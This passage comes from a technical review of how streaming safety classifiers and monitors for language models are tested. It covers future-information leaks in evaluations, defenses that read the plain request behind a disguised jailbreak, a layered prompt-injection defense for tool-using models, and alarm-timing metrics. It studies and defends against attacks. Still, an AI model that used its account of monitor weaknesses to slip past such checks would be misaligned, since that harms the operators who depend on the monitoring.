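- causal memory: the records of all requests j with j < i
- hindsight memory: the records of all requests j with j ≠ i

The two runs used the same requests, documents, search method, ranking rule and limit of 32 memory entries. They differed only in whether those entries could come from later requests. As a control, the researchers built the memory the careless way, from the whole log before the test began, and the results matched those of the hindsight run on every request.

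The audit covered three document collections, two search methods and two artificial arrival orders, for a total of 12 settings. Hindsight raised recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results, by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and all 12 confidence intervals excluded zero. On a different benchmark with real timestamps, the gain was 2.7 points.

Hindsight raised scores by only a few points, but this distorted the measured effect of the memory itself. In every setting, the system did 6.6 to 14.4 points worse with causal memory than with no memory. Hindsight hid 33% to 48% of this loss. In the setting where it hid the most, the memory lowered recall by about 10.8 points, but a test with hindsight would have shown a loss of about 5.6. The researchers also simulated a helpful memory by recording which documents were relevant, as if users had clicked on them. This memory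 added 4.7 to 19.0 points when causal, and hindsight added another 4.1 to 9.6.

How far the test looks ahead also matters. When similar requests arrived in bursts, seeing the next ten requests raised recall by 0.7 to 1.4 points in the tests with the hybrid search method. When requests arrived in random order, it had no clear effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no general rule makes a small look-ahead safe.

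These figures concern retrieval, and the size of the effect may be quite different for safety classifiers. But the mechanism carries over to classifiers with memory, such as the monitor of Brown and colleagues. If a tester built the monitor's groups of similar requests from the whole log, the first request of an attack would already be grouped with the later ones. Attack campaigns often consist of similar requests close together, and even a short look-ahead helped with that pattern in the retrieval tests.

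### Reading what the attacker had hidden

The largest effect measured on safety classifiers involves a different kind of forbidden information. Attackers often disguise a harmful request so that a classifier won't recognize it, and test sets usually store the plain request as well. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares a deployable protocol, in which the defense reads what the attacker sent, with a "granted" protocol, in which it reads the plain request, which no real service receives.

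One text classifier blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests under the deployable protocol and 98 under the granted protocol. The attack success rate fell from between 25% and 48%, depending on the model and the disguise, to 1%. The granted figures alone would make the classifier look like a nearly perfect defense.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO, a defense that judges an exchange for harm and can have the model write a new answer. They used seven combinations of model and attack. In the most extreme one, ECSO appeared to cut the attack success rate by 63 percentage points, but under the deployable protocol the cut was 3 points and not statistically significant. The gap between the protocols was 18 to 60 points in six of the seven combinations. Under the deployable protocol, ECSO still cut the success rate in three of them, by 15 to 27 points.

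The researchers had run the two protocols on different days, and hosted models can change between runs, so they repeated four of the seven combinations with both protocols in one campaign. The gap shrank from 33–60 points to 23–49 points, so most of it came from the difference in protocol. For the other three combinations, some of the gap may be due to changes between the two dates.

The size of the inflation depended on where the plain text entered the defense. It was large for a classifier at the entrance, smaller for ECSO, and absent for a defense that takes a majority vote over already generated answers. The researchers had predicted that ECSO's harm judgment would benefit, but the whole effect came from the stage that writes the new answer, so testers can't rely on intuition to decide which leaks are too small to matter.

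The mistake was easy to make because ECSO's published code builds every stage from a single prompt field, which can't hold both what the attacker sent and what the benchmark recorded. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in four other released test programs and in the benchmark itself, so a researcher who copies the code also copies the mistake. A similar error is easy to make when testing a streaming classifier on a dataset that keeps only the finished response in one field, although the mistake here isn't look-ahead, since the plain request doesn't arrive later.

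### Twenty-four denials in the first 48 requests

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, a defense they had built. Prompt injection means slipping text that overrides an application's instructions into a language model's input, and the Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting such models to tools. CASCADE allows a request, refers it to a human or denies it. They ran it on 5,000 stored texts, 3,479 of them malicious, and reviewed each decision record.

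In the version without a language model as reviewer, CASCADE denied 51 requests. For 24 of them, the recorded reason was that the risk score had exceeded the blocking threshold, and all 24 were among the first 48 of 5,000 requests. CASCADE denied 12 malicious texts early in the run but only referred the same texts to a human when they came up again.

The code shows that this happened because a calibration component supplies the thresholds for each request, and supplies different ones during a warm-up of 50 requests. The published description of the system did not mention this. If the texts had arrived in a different order, CASCADE would have denied different ones.

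How much this matters depends on what counts as a detection. If referrals count, the order changed the label of only one record, and the recall of 94.8% and false-positive rate of 11.7% remain valid. If only denials count, recall was 0.8%, or 28 of 3,479 malicious texts, and 24 of those 28 came from the warm-up. Leaving the first 50 requests unscored would have reduced recall to about 0.1%.

CASCADE used no later information to make these decisions, so this part of the test was causal. However, the surviving notes give different accounts of how the developers chose its thresholds, and in every account all the data came from the 5,000 texts that they later used for the test. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore treat none of their figures as estimates for unseen data.

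### How later information gets in

These audits and a few studies from other fields point to five common routes:

- Centered smoothing. The tester averages each score with its neighbors on both sides, so the score for one token includes tokens that come after it.
- Division by the final length. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied how often a language model goes back on its own steps while solving mathematics problems. On one set of problems, it did so in 4% to 5% of the steps in the last twentieth of a correct solution, against 21% to 25% in a wrong one. Nobody knows where the last twentieth begins until the model has finished, so their rule for stopping early counts the words written so far.
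- Memories, clusters and scales built from the whole stream. A scale is easy to overlook. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, tested a system that advises on student support and admitted only records dated up to the day of the decision. The ranges used to scale those records still came from the full student population. A range of 0 to 100 for exam scores does no harm, but an observed maximum can reveal that something extreme is still to come.
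- Thresholds tuned on the test stream, as with CASCADE.
- Labels used before they would exist. In a deliberately leaky run, Atkinson gave the system each student's final result, and one classifier then matched the reference decisions in 99.4% to 99.9% of cases. In moderation, a classifier may remember that a request was harmful only from the moment a reviewer has confirmed it.

Centered smoothing is the hardest of these to notice because it looks like ordinary noise reduction. Suppose a classifier gives each of the first four tokens a score of 0.1 and every later token 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and the tester smooths the scores over five tokens. The centered average uses the current token and two on each side, while the trailing average uses the current token and up to four before it.

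| Token | Score | Centered average | Trailing average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The centered average at token 5, where the harm begins, is high enough to raise the alarm, but it includes tokens 6 and 7, so it can't be calculated until token 7 arrives. By then the trailing average has also reached 0.58. Away from the edges of the stream, the two columns contain the same numbers, but the centered column lists each one two tokens before it can be calculated.

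Two papers on power grids by largely the same researchers show both choices. In *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification*, Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos (2026) trained eight neural networks to recognize faults and attacks in simulated measurements. They smoothed the output with a centered average over one 80-sample cycle of the alternating current, and stated that this adds about 8.3 milliseconds of look-ahead. Their average times from the start of a fault to the correct classification ranged from 3.4 to 14.8 milliseconds. Five of the eight were below 8.3 milliseconds, so they can't include the wait for the second half of the window. With the wait added, the fastest network would take about 11.7 milliseconds instead of 3.4. The researchers separately reported a further 57 to 89 milliseconds of computation, which would delay a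 real system far more.

In the later paper, *The Price of a Cycle*, Abukhousa, Muhmmed and colleagues (2026) used a trailing average and rejected the centered one because it "would leak future samples". They also took their scales from the training data alone and tested on a separate replayed stream. Their fastest network needed 2.8 milliseconds on average, so a causal average doesn't have to be slow. But the two papers simulate different grids, so the difference between their times doesn't measure the leak.

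### Cutting the stream

Anyone who has the raw log can look for such leaks by deleting the future. Write dᵢ(n) for the decision on item i when the test program has the whole stream of n items, and dᵢ(t) for the decision when the stream ends at item t. A causal test requires

dᵢ(t) = dᵢ(n) for every i ≤ t.

This is the earlier comparison of two responses with the same first t tokens, except that one of them simply stops there. It takes four steps:

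1. Run the whole stream and save every score and decision.
2. Run it again without changes, to see how much the results vary by themselves. CASCADE's optional language-model reviewer, for example, did not give repeatable verdicts on individual texts even with its randomness setting at zero.
3. Delete everything after item t, including stored caches, and rebuild all memories, clusters and averages from what remains.
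4. Run the shortened stream and compare the results up to t with the first run.

The tester should compare scores as well as decisions, because a leak can change a score without moving it across the threshold. If the real service buffers text, only the results for decisions due by t have to agree.

Cutting a 500-token response after every token takes 125,250 classifier checks instead of 500, so testers will usually try only a few cuts, and where they place them matters. A centered average that reaches h tokens ahead affects only the last h decisions before the cut, and only if the scores are changing there, so some cuts should fall close to alarms. For leaks through memory, early cuts work better because they remove more of the future. In the retrieval audit, hindsight added 7.3 points of recall a fifth of the way through the stream and 1.4 points four fifths of the way through.

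| Leak | Does cutting the stream reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Centered smoothing | Yes, in the decisions just before the cut |
| Division by the final length | Yes |
| Memory, clusters or scales from the whole stream | Yes, if the tester rebuilds them after the cut |
| Threshold tuned on the test stream | Only if the tester repeats the tuning after the cut |
| Training data from after the test period | Only if the tester repeats the training after the cut |
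| Label used too early | Only if the cut removes labels by the date they arrived |
| Plain text behind a disguised request | No |

Comparing the two runs can't reveal that someone chose a threshold after seeing the results, or that a classifier has already trained on later data, because both runs use the same threshold and classifier. The tester has to look at dates instead. Zhou and colleagues propose dating anything derived from data by the latest record that went into it. By that rule, a fixed threshold or a trained model is admissible only if the latest record used to produce it is older than the first test item. A classifier that keeps learning has to meet the rule again at each decision.

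Cutting the stream by record date can miss leaks from late labels. Suppose a reviewer confirms on Friday that a request from Monday was harmful, and the tester cuts the stream at Wednesday. Monday's record stays in the cut stream with Friday's label attached, so the two runs agree even though both used information from the future. To catch this, the tester has to store an arrival date for each label and cut by that date. No cut can expose the leak in the guardrail study, because the plain request is in the same record as the disguised one. Someone has to find that leak by comparing the classifier's actual input with what the server would have received.

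A later record can enter the calculation without changing the decision, so identical decisions don't prove that the classifier used nothing from the future. Zhou and colleagues therefore also log which memory entries the system used for each request and count those that came from later requests. In a causal run, the count must be zero. In their hindsight runs, later requests supplied 50% to 54% of the entries used.

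CASCADE's warm-up would pass all of these checks because its early denials depended only on what came before. Replaying the same requests in a different order would reveal the warm-up effect, and is a useful extra test for any classifier with memory or self-adjusting thresholds. However, a change in the results shows only that order matters, not that anything leaked.

When a check finds a leak, deleting the affected requests from the results isn't enough, because that changes the mix of requests in the test and leaves the contaminated memory in place for the remaining requests. Zhou and colleagues recommend rebuilding every memory from the original log and running the whole test again.

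## Replaying stored responses token by token

The most common test of streaming classifiers replays a stored response one token at a time, so the classifier makes each decision without seeing later tokens. Public datasets hold thousands of finished responses, each with a label. The tester shows the classifier the prompt with the first token of a response, then with the first two tokens, and so on to the end, and records whether the classifier ever flags the response. If the formatting and the schedule of checks match the live service, a deterministic classifier gives the same verdicts in the replay as it would have given while the model was writing.

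### One pass, or one run per prefix

Most language models read from left to right, so their internal activations at token 40 depend only on the prompt and the first 40 tokens of the response. A classifier that works from these activations can therefore process a finished response in a single pass and still give a valid verdict for every prefix. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) does this with a small module attached to the guarded model. At each token, the module picks four of the model's layers to read and updates a running estimate of the risk.

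Other classifiers need a separate run for each prefix. In ModernBERT, for example, attention runs in both directions, so each new token can change the representations of earlier ones. Llama Guard generates its verdict after processing the text, so it must generate a new verdict for each prefix. A 500-token response then takes 500 runs, so testers often check every ten tokens instead.

SIREN, an earlier classifier, averages the activations over the whole prompt and response and judges the average. Using that average for a verdict at token 40 would be look-ahead. Wei and colleagues replaced it with a running average. For a prompt of n tokens with activations u and a response with activations h, the average after t response tokens is

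mₜ = (u₁ + … + uₙ + h₁ + … + hₜ) / (n + t).

One pass supplies all the activations, and SIREN's trained classifier then scores each average in turn. The researchers note that this adaptation is not part of SIREN. It makes the test causal but gives SIREN unfamiliar inputs, because it was trained only on averages over whole exchanges. After the first response token, a 100-token prompt makes up 100 of the 101 tokens in the average, so an alarming question might trigger the classifier when the answer has barely begun. SIREN also processes only the first 512 tokens of each exchange, although some of the test responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

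A classifier can use a response's final length in a less visible way. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reads a guarded model's activations and updates its risk estimate with a step size. During training, the step size is 1 divided by the length of the response. For live use and testing, the researchers fix it at 1/2,048, which keeps the test causal but creates a slight mismatch with training.

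### Two F1 scores from the same replay

Papers on streaming classifiers usually report two scores: response F1, which uses only the verdict at the last token, and streaming F1, which applies the first-alarm rule to all checks. Wei and colleagues calculated both scores for their own classifier and several others, on 1,000 responses to S-Eval prompts and 1,725 responses to WildGuard prompts. The open model Qwen3-8B generated all of these responses.

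| Classifier | S-Eval, response F1 | S-Eval, streaming F1 | WildGuard, response F1 | WildGuard, streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADTGuard | 93.7% | 93.6% | 83.9% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 93.4% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 93.4% | 88.1% | 85.9% | 79.0% |
| SentGuard | 92.5% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.4% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| SIREN | 92.2% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 55.9% |
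| Kelp | 88.1% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 60.1% |

Qwen3Guard Gen judges a text as a whole, while Qwen3Guard Stream gives a verdict on each token. In this test, both Qwen3Guard versions, SentGuard and Llama Guard 4 checked every ten tokens, and the other three classifiers checked every token. All had trained on examples from the same dataset.

On S-Eval, the top six classifiers are within 1.5 points of each other on response F1 but almost 14 points apart on streaming F1. A buyer who compared only response F1 could therefore choose a classifier that does much worse on streaming than the best of the six.

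The last token is one of the checks, so the streaming rule can only add flags to those of the last-token rule. Added flags raise recall or the FPR, but F1 can move either way. With H harmful responses in the test, F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by H plus the number of all flags. If the streaming rule adds a harmful responses and b harmless ones to the flagged set, F1 rises only when

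a / (a + b) > F1 / 2,

where the F1 on the right is the response F1. SentGuard on S-Eval starts at 92.5%, so more than 46% of its additional flags would have to be right, and there is little harm left to catch. Kelp on WildGuard starts at 53.6%. It has missed a lot of harm at the last token, and 27% of correct additional flags are enough to raise its score.

Most classifiers in the table used a fixed default threshold for both scores. Part of the gap might disappear if the testers set the streaming threshold on the running maximum instead.

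### When training marks harmless openings as harmful

Much of the gap comes from the training labels. Datasets normally label whole responses, and the simplest way to train a token-level classifier is to give every token the label of its response. "Sure, here is an overview" is then labeled harmful whenever something harmful follows, so the classifier learns to flag ordinary openings.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect on S-Eval, where the test set has 467 harmless and 533 harmful responses. A version trained with the response label on every token missed 10 harmful responses but flagged 137 harmless ones, a streaming FPR of 29%. For the standard version, they changed the targets after each round of training so that the new targets rose where the predicted risk had risen within a harmful response. This version flagged 38 harmless responses (8%) and missed 31 harmful ones. Response F1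 differs by only one percentage point, at 92.7% for the first version and 93.7% for the second.

The ablation, which adds the parts of the system one by one, supports the same conclusion. The module that tracks risk across layers and tokens raised response F1 by 4.8 points and streaming F1 by 1.4. Adding the refined targets then raised response F1 by 0.8 points and streaming F1 by 6.1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but 6.1 points is a large gain.

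Li, Wu and colleagues addressed the same problem with a cruder assumption. Kelp's training treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. In between, it discourages jumps and any fall in the predicted risk. On WildGuard prompts, this raised streaming F1 from 0.51 to 0.83 and left response F1 almost unchanged at about 0.85. A classifier trained this way may react a little late to responses that are harmful from their first words, because the training wrongly treats those words as harmless.

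A third approach is to train on prefixes that have their own labels, as Yu and colleagues did for SentGuard. On the WildGuard test set, this raised the share of harmful responses caught within the first two sentences from 61% to 89%. They argue that a shift in the threshold can't explain the improvement because it persists at later sentences, but a lower threshold would also catch more at every sentence. The comparison includes no false-positive rate for the version without prefix training, so it doesn't rule out a threshold shift.

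### What flagging everything scores

Some streaming F1 scores that look moderate belong to classifiers that have stopped discriminating. If a share π of the test responses is harmful, a classifier that flags every response has a recall of 100% and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

On S-Eval, π is 53.3% and the formula gives 69.54%. SIREN had the same streaming F1 in one of Wei and colleagues' runs, which used activations from the Gemma-7B model. Its response F1 in that run was 78.74%.

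The same thing happened in the main comparison for Kelp. Two of its four test sets use prompts that combine images and text. One has 110 harmful responses out of 200, and the other has 119 out of 200. Flagging every response gives F1 scores of 0.7097 and 0.7461 on these sets. DSA:PLR, one of the rival probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations), got exactly these scores, so it almost certainly flagged every response in both.

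Kelp's headline result is an average streaming F1 "15.61% higher" than the best earlier method. The figure matches the difference in percentage points between Kelp's average of 0.841 and DSA:PLR's 0.684, and Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DSA's developers had not aimed at streaming detection. In the same table, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019, averaged 0.799. In a further test, ShieldGemma 2 averaged 0.820 after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data. Kelp still led both on average, with far fewer parameters, but by two to four points rather than 16.

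### Waiting for several flagged tokens

If single tokens cause many false alarms, an operator can require several high-scoring tokens before raising one. The Streaming Content Monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) scores each token, counts those at or above a threshold, and raises the alarm when the count reaches k.

The following scores are invented, with a threshold of 0.7.

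| Token | Score | Flagged tokens so far | Flagged tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 4 |

A rule that needs only one flagged token (k = 1) fires at token 2. A rule that needs four flagged tokens in total fires at token 7, and one that needs four in a row fires at token 10. If the response had been harmless and the scores had stayed low after token 5, only the k = 1 rule would have raised a false alarm.

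The Kelp paper describes the monitor as waiting for four consecutive flagged tokens, but the published formula adds up all flagged tokens so far. The two rules behave very differently on long responses because the total never resets. Suppose each token of a harmless response has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged. Requiring a total of four flags then causes a false alarm in about 0.2% of 500-token responses, compared with 39% if one flag is enough. But nearly three quarters of 5,000-token responses reach a total of four. Four wrong flags in a row would be extremely rare at either length if errors were independent. In practice errors cluster, since one misclassified sentence can produce a whole run of them.

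In the replays by Li, Sheng and colleagues, raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. They chose k = 4 based on validation F1.

They trained their monitor on FineHarm, a dataset they built from 29,000 prompt-response pairs, about 12,800 of which have harmful responses. A language model labeled each sentence, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. The token labels are therefore inexact, since an ordinary noun counts as harmful if its sentence does.

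On the FineHarm test set, the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor flagged 98.0% of the harmful responses and 2.1% of the harmless ones. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, was 97.9%. A classifier of the same size that judged only finished responses scored 98.2%, so deciding early lowered macro F1 by only 0.3 percentage points.

The paper also compares its monitors with ordinary classifiers rerun on every prefix. The 7-billion-parameter classifier flagged 37% of harmless responses and had a macro F1 of 78.6%, against 97.5% for the monitor of the same size. This comparison probably exaggerates the monitor's advantage, because the ordinary classifier did best at the highest token threshold and value of k that the researchers tried (0.9 and 10), and stricter settings might have improved it further.

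The paper's abstract reports a macro F1 above 0.95 after the first 18% of tokens on average. The 18% is the average position of the alarm in harmful responses. About half of the alarms came within the first 10% of the response and over 80% within the first 30%. The monitor must read a harmless response in full to clear it, so the F1 score doesn't measure performance when every response is cut off at 18%. The alarm's position also depends on where the harm began.

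Li, Wu and colleagues later trained Kelp on FineHarm and let a single token trigger a flag. Kelp flagged 99.1% of harmful and 3.6% of harmless responses, for a macro F1 of 97.6%, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter monitor with its count of four. Kelp also did not need the token labels. A counting rule helps when scores fluctuate, but it may be unnecessary if training has already made them steady.

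### Checking at punctuation marks

SentGuard checks only at the ends of sentences, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues report its Detection@K, the share of harmful responses flagged within the first K sentences, and its streaming FPR. On average across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within the first two sentences and had a streaming FPR of 7.41%.

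The "sentences" are short because the program splits text at commas as well as full stops, including the points in abbreviations and decimals. The average piece in the latency test had about ten tokens, so two "sentences" are often a couple of clauses.

| Test set | SentGuard, caught within two sentences | SentGuard, streaming FPR | Qwen3Guard-Stream, caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream, streaming FPR |
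|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 12.6% |

Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe and trained SentGuard on a separate part of it. On the other four sets, SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream have similar average streaming FPRs (8.1% and 8.5%). SentGuard still leads in early detection without StreamSafe (91% against 78%), though most of that lead comes from WildGuardTest. The FPRs behind the 7.41% average also vary widely between sets, and an operator whose traffic resembles Safe-RLHF would interrupt about one harmless response in seven.

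SentGuard can output "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and the streaming tests count "uncertain" as an alarm, which favours early alarms. An operator who blocks only on "unsafe" should see fewer false alarms and later detection.

StreamSafe also gives the starkest example of a good offline classifier failing in a stream. Its test set has 683 harmless responses, many with a visible reasoning part before the answer. The classifier WildGuard-7B had an F1 of 95.4% on the finished responses, which allows for about 50 errors of any kind. When run on the same responses piece by piece, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones (about 310) at some point.

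A classifier's score can also drop if the tester changes when it checks the text. In the S-Eval and WildGuard replays of Wei and colleagues, SentGuard had to judge the text every ten tokens, often in the middle of a clause, and its streaming F1 was about ten points below its response F1. On three other datasets, they let it check at the ends of sentences, and its streaming F1 was higher than its response F1. The datasets also differ, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference, but the low figures in the first table shouldn't count as SentGuard's performance in its intended use.

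### Who wrote the responses

Li, Wu and colleagues criticize researchers who call their probes real-time but test them after the fact, on text that older models or people wrote. In such a test, the guarded model only supplies activations and generates no text.

The responses in FineHarm come from an uncensored Llama model and an existing collection, while the monitor trained on them is a modified Qwen2.5. Yu and colleagues replay stored responses and even use them to estimate the delay for users. Wei and colleagues state that their streaming F1 comes from replaying stored text.

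But a test on stored text doesn't have to involve look-ahead. The complaint is stronger when it concerns the kind of text, because a classifier might do well on one model's style and badly on another's.

To deal with this, the Kelp paper introduces StreamGuardBench, a set of 268,000 prompt-response pairs. The prompts come from four safety datasets, and the responses come from ten open models, five for text and five that also accept images. Each probe can therefore train and test on text from the model it guards. This fixes the mismatch in text but not the rest of the complaint, because the responses are still stored and Kelp still judges them in a replay. In the comparison on FineHarm, Kelp itself read Qwen2.5's activations on text that Qwen2.5 hadn't written.

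The evidence is mixed on whether it matters which model wrote the responses. When the researchers trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B on responses from the larger Qwen3-14B, it did nearly as well as when they used Qwen3-8B's own responses. Training on responses from Llama-3.1-8B worked notably worse, especially for streaming F1. In *ADTGuard*, Wei and colleagues trained and tested on Qwen3-8B's responses but took the activations from three different models. On S-Eval, streaming F1 was 93.6% with a Qwen model, 93.1% with a Llama model and 93.5% with a Gemma model. On WildGuard prompts, it varied more, from 82.5% to 85.9%. Matching the training text to the live text therefore seems to matter more than taking the activations from the model that wrote the text.

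Differences in implementation can be larger than either effect. Kelp's own paper reports a streaming F1 of 83.3% on the WildGuard prompts with Qwen3-8B. Wei and colleagues retrained Kelp on the same benchmark with the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has no instruction training, and got 60.1%. With a Llama model, they got 73.0%. The two papers differ in the model version, the input format and the layer that Kelp reads, and the published figures don't show which of these caused the drop.

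The Kelp paper also estimates how much a classifier would reduce harmful output in real use. When every flagged response was replaced with a standard refusal, the share of harmful responses fell from 16.5% to 2.0% under the streaming rule. This is another way of reporting recall, because if 2.0 of every 16.5 harmful responses remain, Kelp caught about 88% of them. Combined with Kelp's streaming F1, that recall implies about 65 false alarms among the 1,441 harmless responses, or 4.5%, which the harmful-output figure does not include.

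### Too much harm and too few harmless responses

The people who assembled the datasets set the share of harmful responses in these tests. In the five datasets that Wei and colleagues used, between 16% and 57% of the test responses are harmful. On S-Eval, ADTGuard flagged 502 of 533 harmful responses and 38 of 467 harmless ones, a precision of 93%. At the same flagging rates, precision would fall to about 10% if one response in 100 were harmful.

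These datasets also could not confirm a much lower FPR. The largest has 1,441 harmless test responses, about half the number needed to support a claim of 0.1%. The labels are also not accurate enough for such a claim. The language model Kimi-K2 labeled most of StreamGuardBench, and its labels matched human judgment in 97% of cases in a trial. At an FPR of 0.1%, only one or two of the 1,441 responses would cause a false alarm, and label errors could easily outnumber these false alarms.

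The replay also continues after an alarm as if nothing had happened. Streaming F1 scores an alarm at token 5 the same as one at token 500, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. In a live service, the alarm would cut off the response, and the user might rephrase the question and try again. A stored response contains no second attempt, so a replay can't count the harmful answers that get through on a retry, or the harmless users who give up after being cut off.

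## Whether the alarm comes in time

A harmful response counts toward recall if the classifier flags it at any point. Suppose 100 test responses have 20 sentences each and turn harmful at sentence 10. Classifier A flags 90 of them at sentence 10, B flags 90 at sentence 20, and C flags 90 at sentence 1. All three have a recall of 90%, although B flags responses after the user has read everything and C flags them before any harmful content has appeared.

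C's mistake may not show up in the FPR either. If all the harmless responses in the test answer harmless questions, a classifier can reach a low FPR by judging the question and ignoring the answer. In a live service, that classifier would interrupt a model that was about to refuse a harmful request. To tell A, B and C apart, a tester has to know the onset, the point in each response where the harm begins.

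### Three ways to find the onset

The most direct way to find where the harm begins is to have people mark the harmful words. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses, and the first marked token counts as the onset. The researchers chose responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate, so the labels are probably cleaner than they would be for typical responses.

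For the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), researchers at Ant Group manually checked the rule-based token labels in FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor's dataset, and found substantial noise. They also object to token labels in principle, because whether a word is harmful often depends on the words around it.

Their own benchmark, SingStreamBench, labels prefixes instead. A program splits the response into sentences u₁, u₂ and so on, and a language model, Kimi-K2.6, judges the growing prefixes

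Pⱼ = u₁ + u₂ + … + uⱼ

in order, until it finds the first unsafe one. The onset is the start of the sentence that changed the verdict. Kimi-K2.6 sees nothing after that sentence, but it has read the sentence to its end. The first word therefore counts as harmful because of words that follow it, and a streaming classifier that gives the first word a low score loses points for something it couldn't have known.

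Sampled continuations show what usually follows a prefix. *Predict, Don't React* uses them to train its classifier, StreamGuard (which has nothing to do with the StreamGuardBench dataset). For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a response, language models write M continuations, and a judge J gives each completed response a harm score between 0 and 1. The training target is the average:

vₜ = (1/M) × Σ J(x, y₁, …, yₜ, continuation m), summed over m = 1, …, M.

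Four models generate four continuations each, so M is 16, and Qwen3Guard-8B judges them. If it scores four continuations 1 and the other twelve 0, the target is 0.25. At the last token there is nothing left to forecast, so the target is the label of the response. The developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream also sample continuations, but use them to find a single boundary and label every earlier token safe.

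An invented example shows how the labels differ. A user asks a model to write a letter to a former colleague, and the letter turns into blackmail.

| Sentence | Label of the whole letter | Label of the prefix | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I hope you're settling in at the new office. | harmful | harmless | 0.05 |
| 2. I've been looking through my photos of last year's party. | harmful | harmless | 0.15 |
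| 3. I wonder what your wife would make of them. | harmful | harmless | 0.80 |
| 4. Send me £500 by Friday, or she'll find out. | harmful | harmful | 1.00 |

An alarm at sentence 3 is premature under the prefix label, but a forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 should raise one there. That alarm would have kept the service from showing the demand for money, and it would also have cut off any letter that continued with a harmless joke about the photos.

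### Safe openings with two endings

In most public datasets, harmful responses turn harmful near the start. A classifier that reacts to the question therefore seems both accurate and fast. SingStreamBench includes six tiers of controls for this.

| Tier | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original |
| 1 | Harmful | Refusal |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, then a safe continuation |
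| 3 | Original | Added background or disclaimer, then harmful text |
| 4 | Original, after added background text | Original harmful response |
| 5 | One harmful question among harmless ones | Safe text, then harmful text |

For tier 2, the researchers took responses with a safe opening and had a model continue them safely. When the original response turned harmful, this produced a pair with the same question and opening but different endings. A causal classifier receives identical input for both until they diverge, so an alarm during the shared opening is premature on the harmful response and false on the safe one. A classifier that reacts only to the question flags both members of every pair, so its recall and FPR on the pairs are equal.

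Tier 1 tests the same weakness with a refusal in place of the safe continuation. Tiers 3 to 5 make the onset harder to find by adding safe text before it.

The core set has 210 samples that people checked by hand, and the full set has 2,428. Each original response was included only if three language models gave it the same label. This removes labeling errors but also borderline cases, which a live service can't avoid.

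The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives two AUCs for each classifier. The response AUC compares the highest score in each response with the label of the whole response. The token AUC compares the score at every token with the label at that position, so it falls when a classifier gives high scores to a safe opening. The table shows the results for the core set.

| Classifier | Response AUC | Token AUC |
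|---|---|---|
| Kelp's training method | 0.994 | 0.909 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ training method | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| Equal weight on every token | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, strict setting | 0.967 | 0.890 |

The probes in the first four rows share the same language model, architecture and training data, and differ only in training method. Kelp's method has the highest response AUC but a lower token AUC than even equal weighting. A likely reason is that Kelp's training discourages jumps in the score, so the score has to start rising before the harm begins.

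SingProbe and the Constitutional Classifiers++ method both learn from labels of whole responses, but give more weight to tokens with a high predicted risk. In a harmful response, most of the weight then falls on the harmful part, so the label has little effect on the safe opening. As a safeguard against arbitrary predictions early in training, SingProbe weights all tokens equally until their scores begin to differ. Its token AUC averages 0.9481 over three datasets, against 0.9478 for the other method, so the results give little reason to think the safeguard matters.

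Token AUC exposes premature reactions better than response AUC does, but like any AUC, it doesn't measure how many alarms would arrive in time at a threshold an operator could use.

### On time, late or missed

*Predict, Don't React* counts alarms at a fixed operating point on 813 harmful responses from QwenGuardTest, a dataset that marks the sentence in which each response becomes unsafe. An alarm requires two unsafe verdicts in a row. It is on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence and late after that. The table also gives each classifier's false positive rate (FPR) on the harmless responses in a different test, XSTest.

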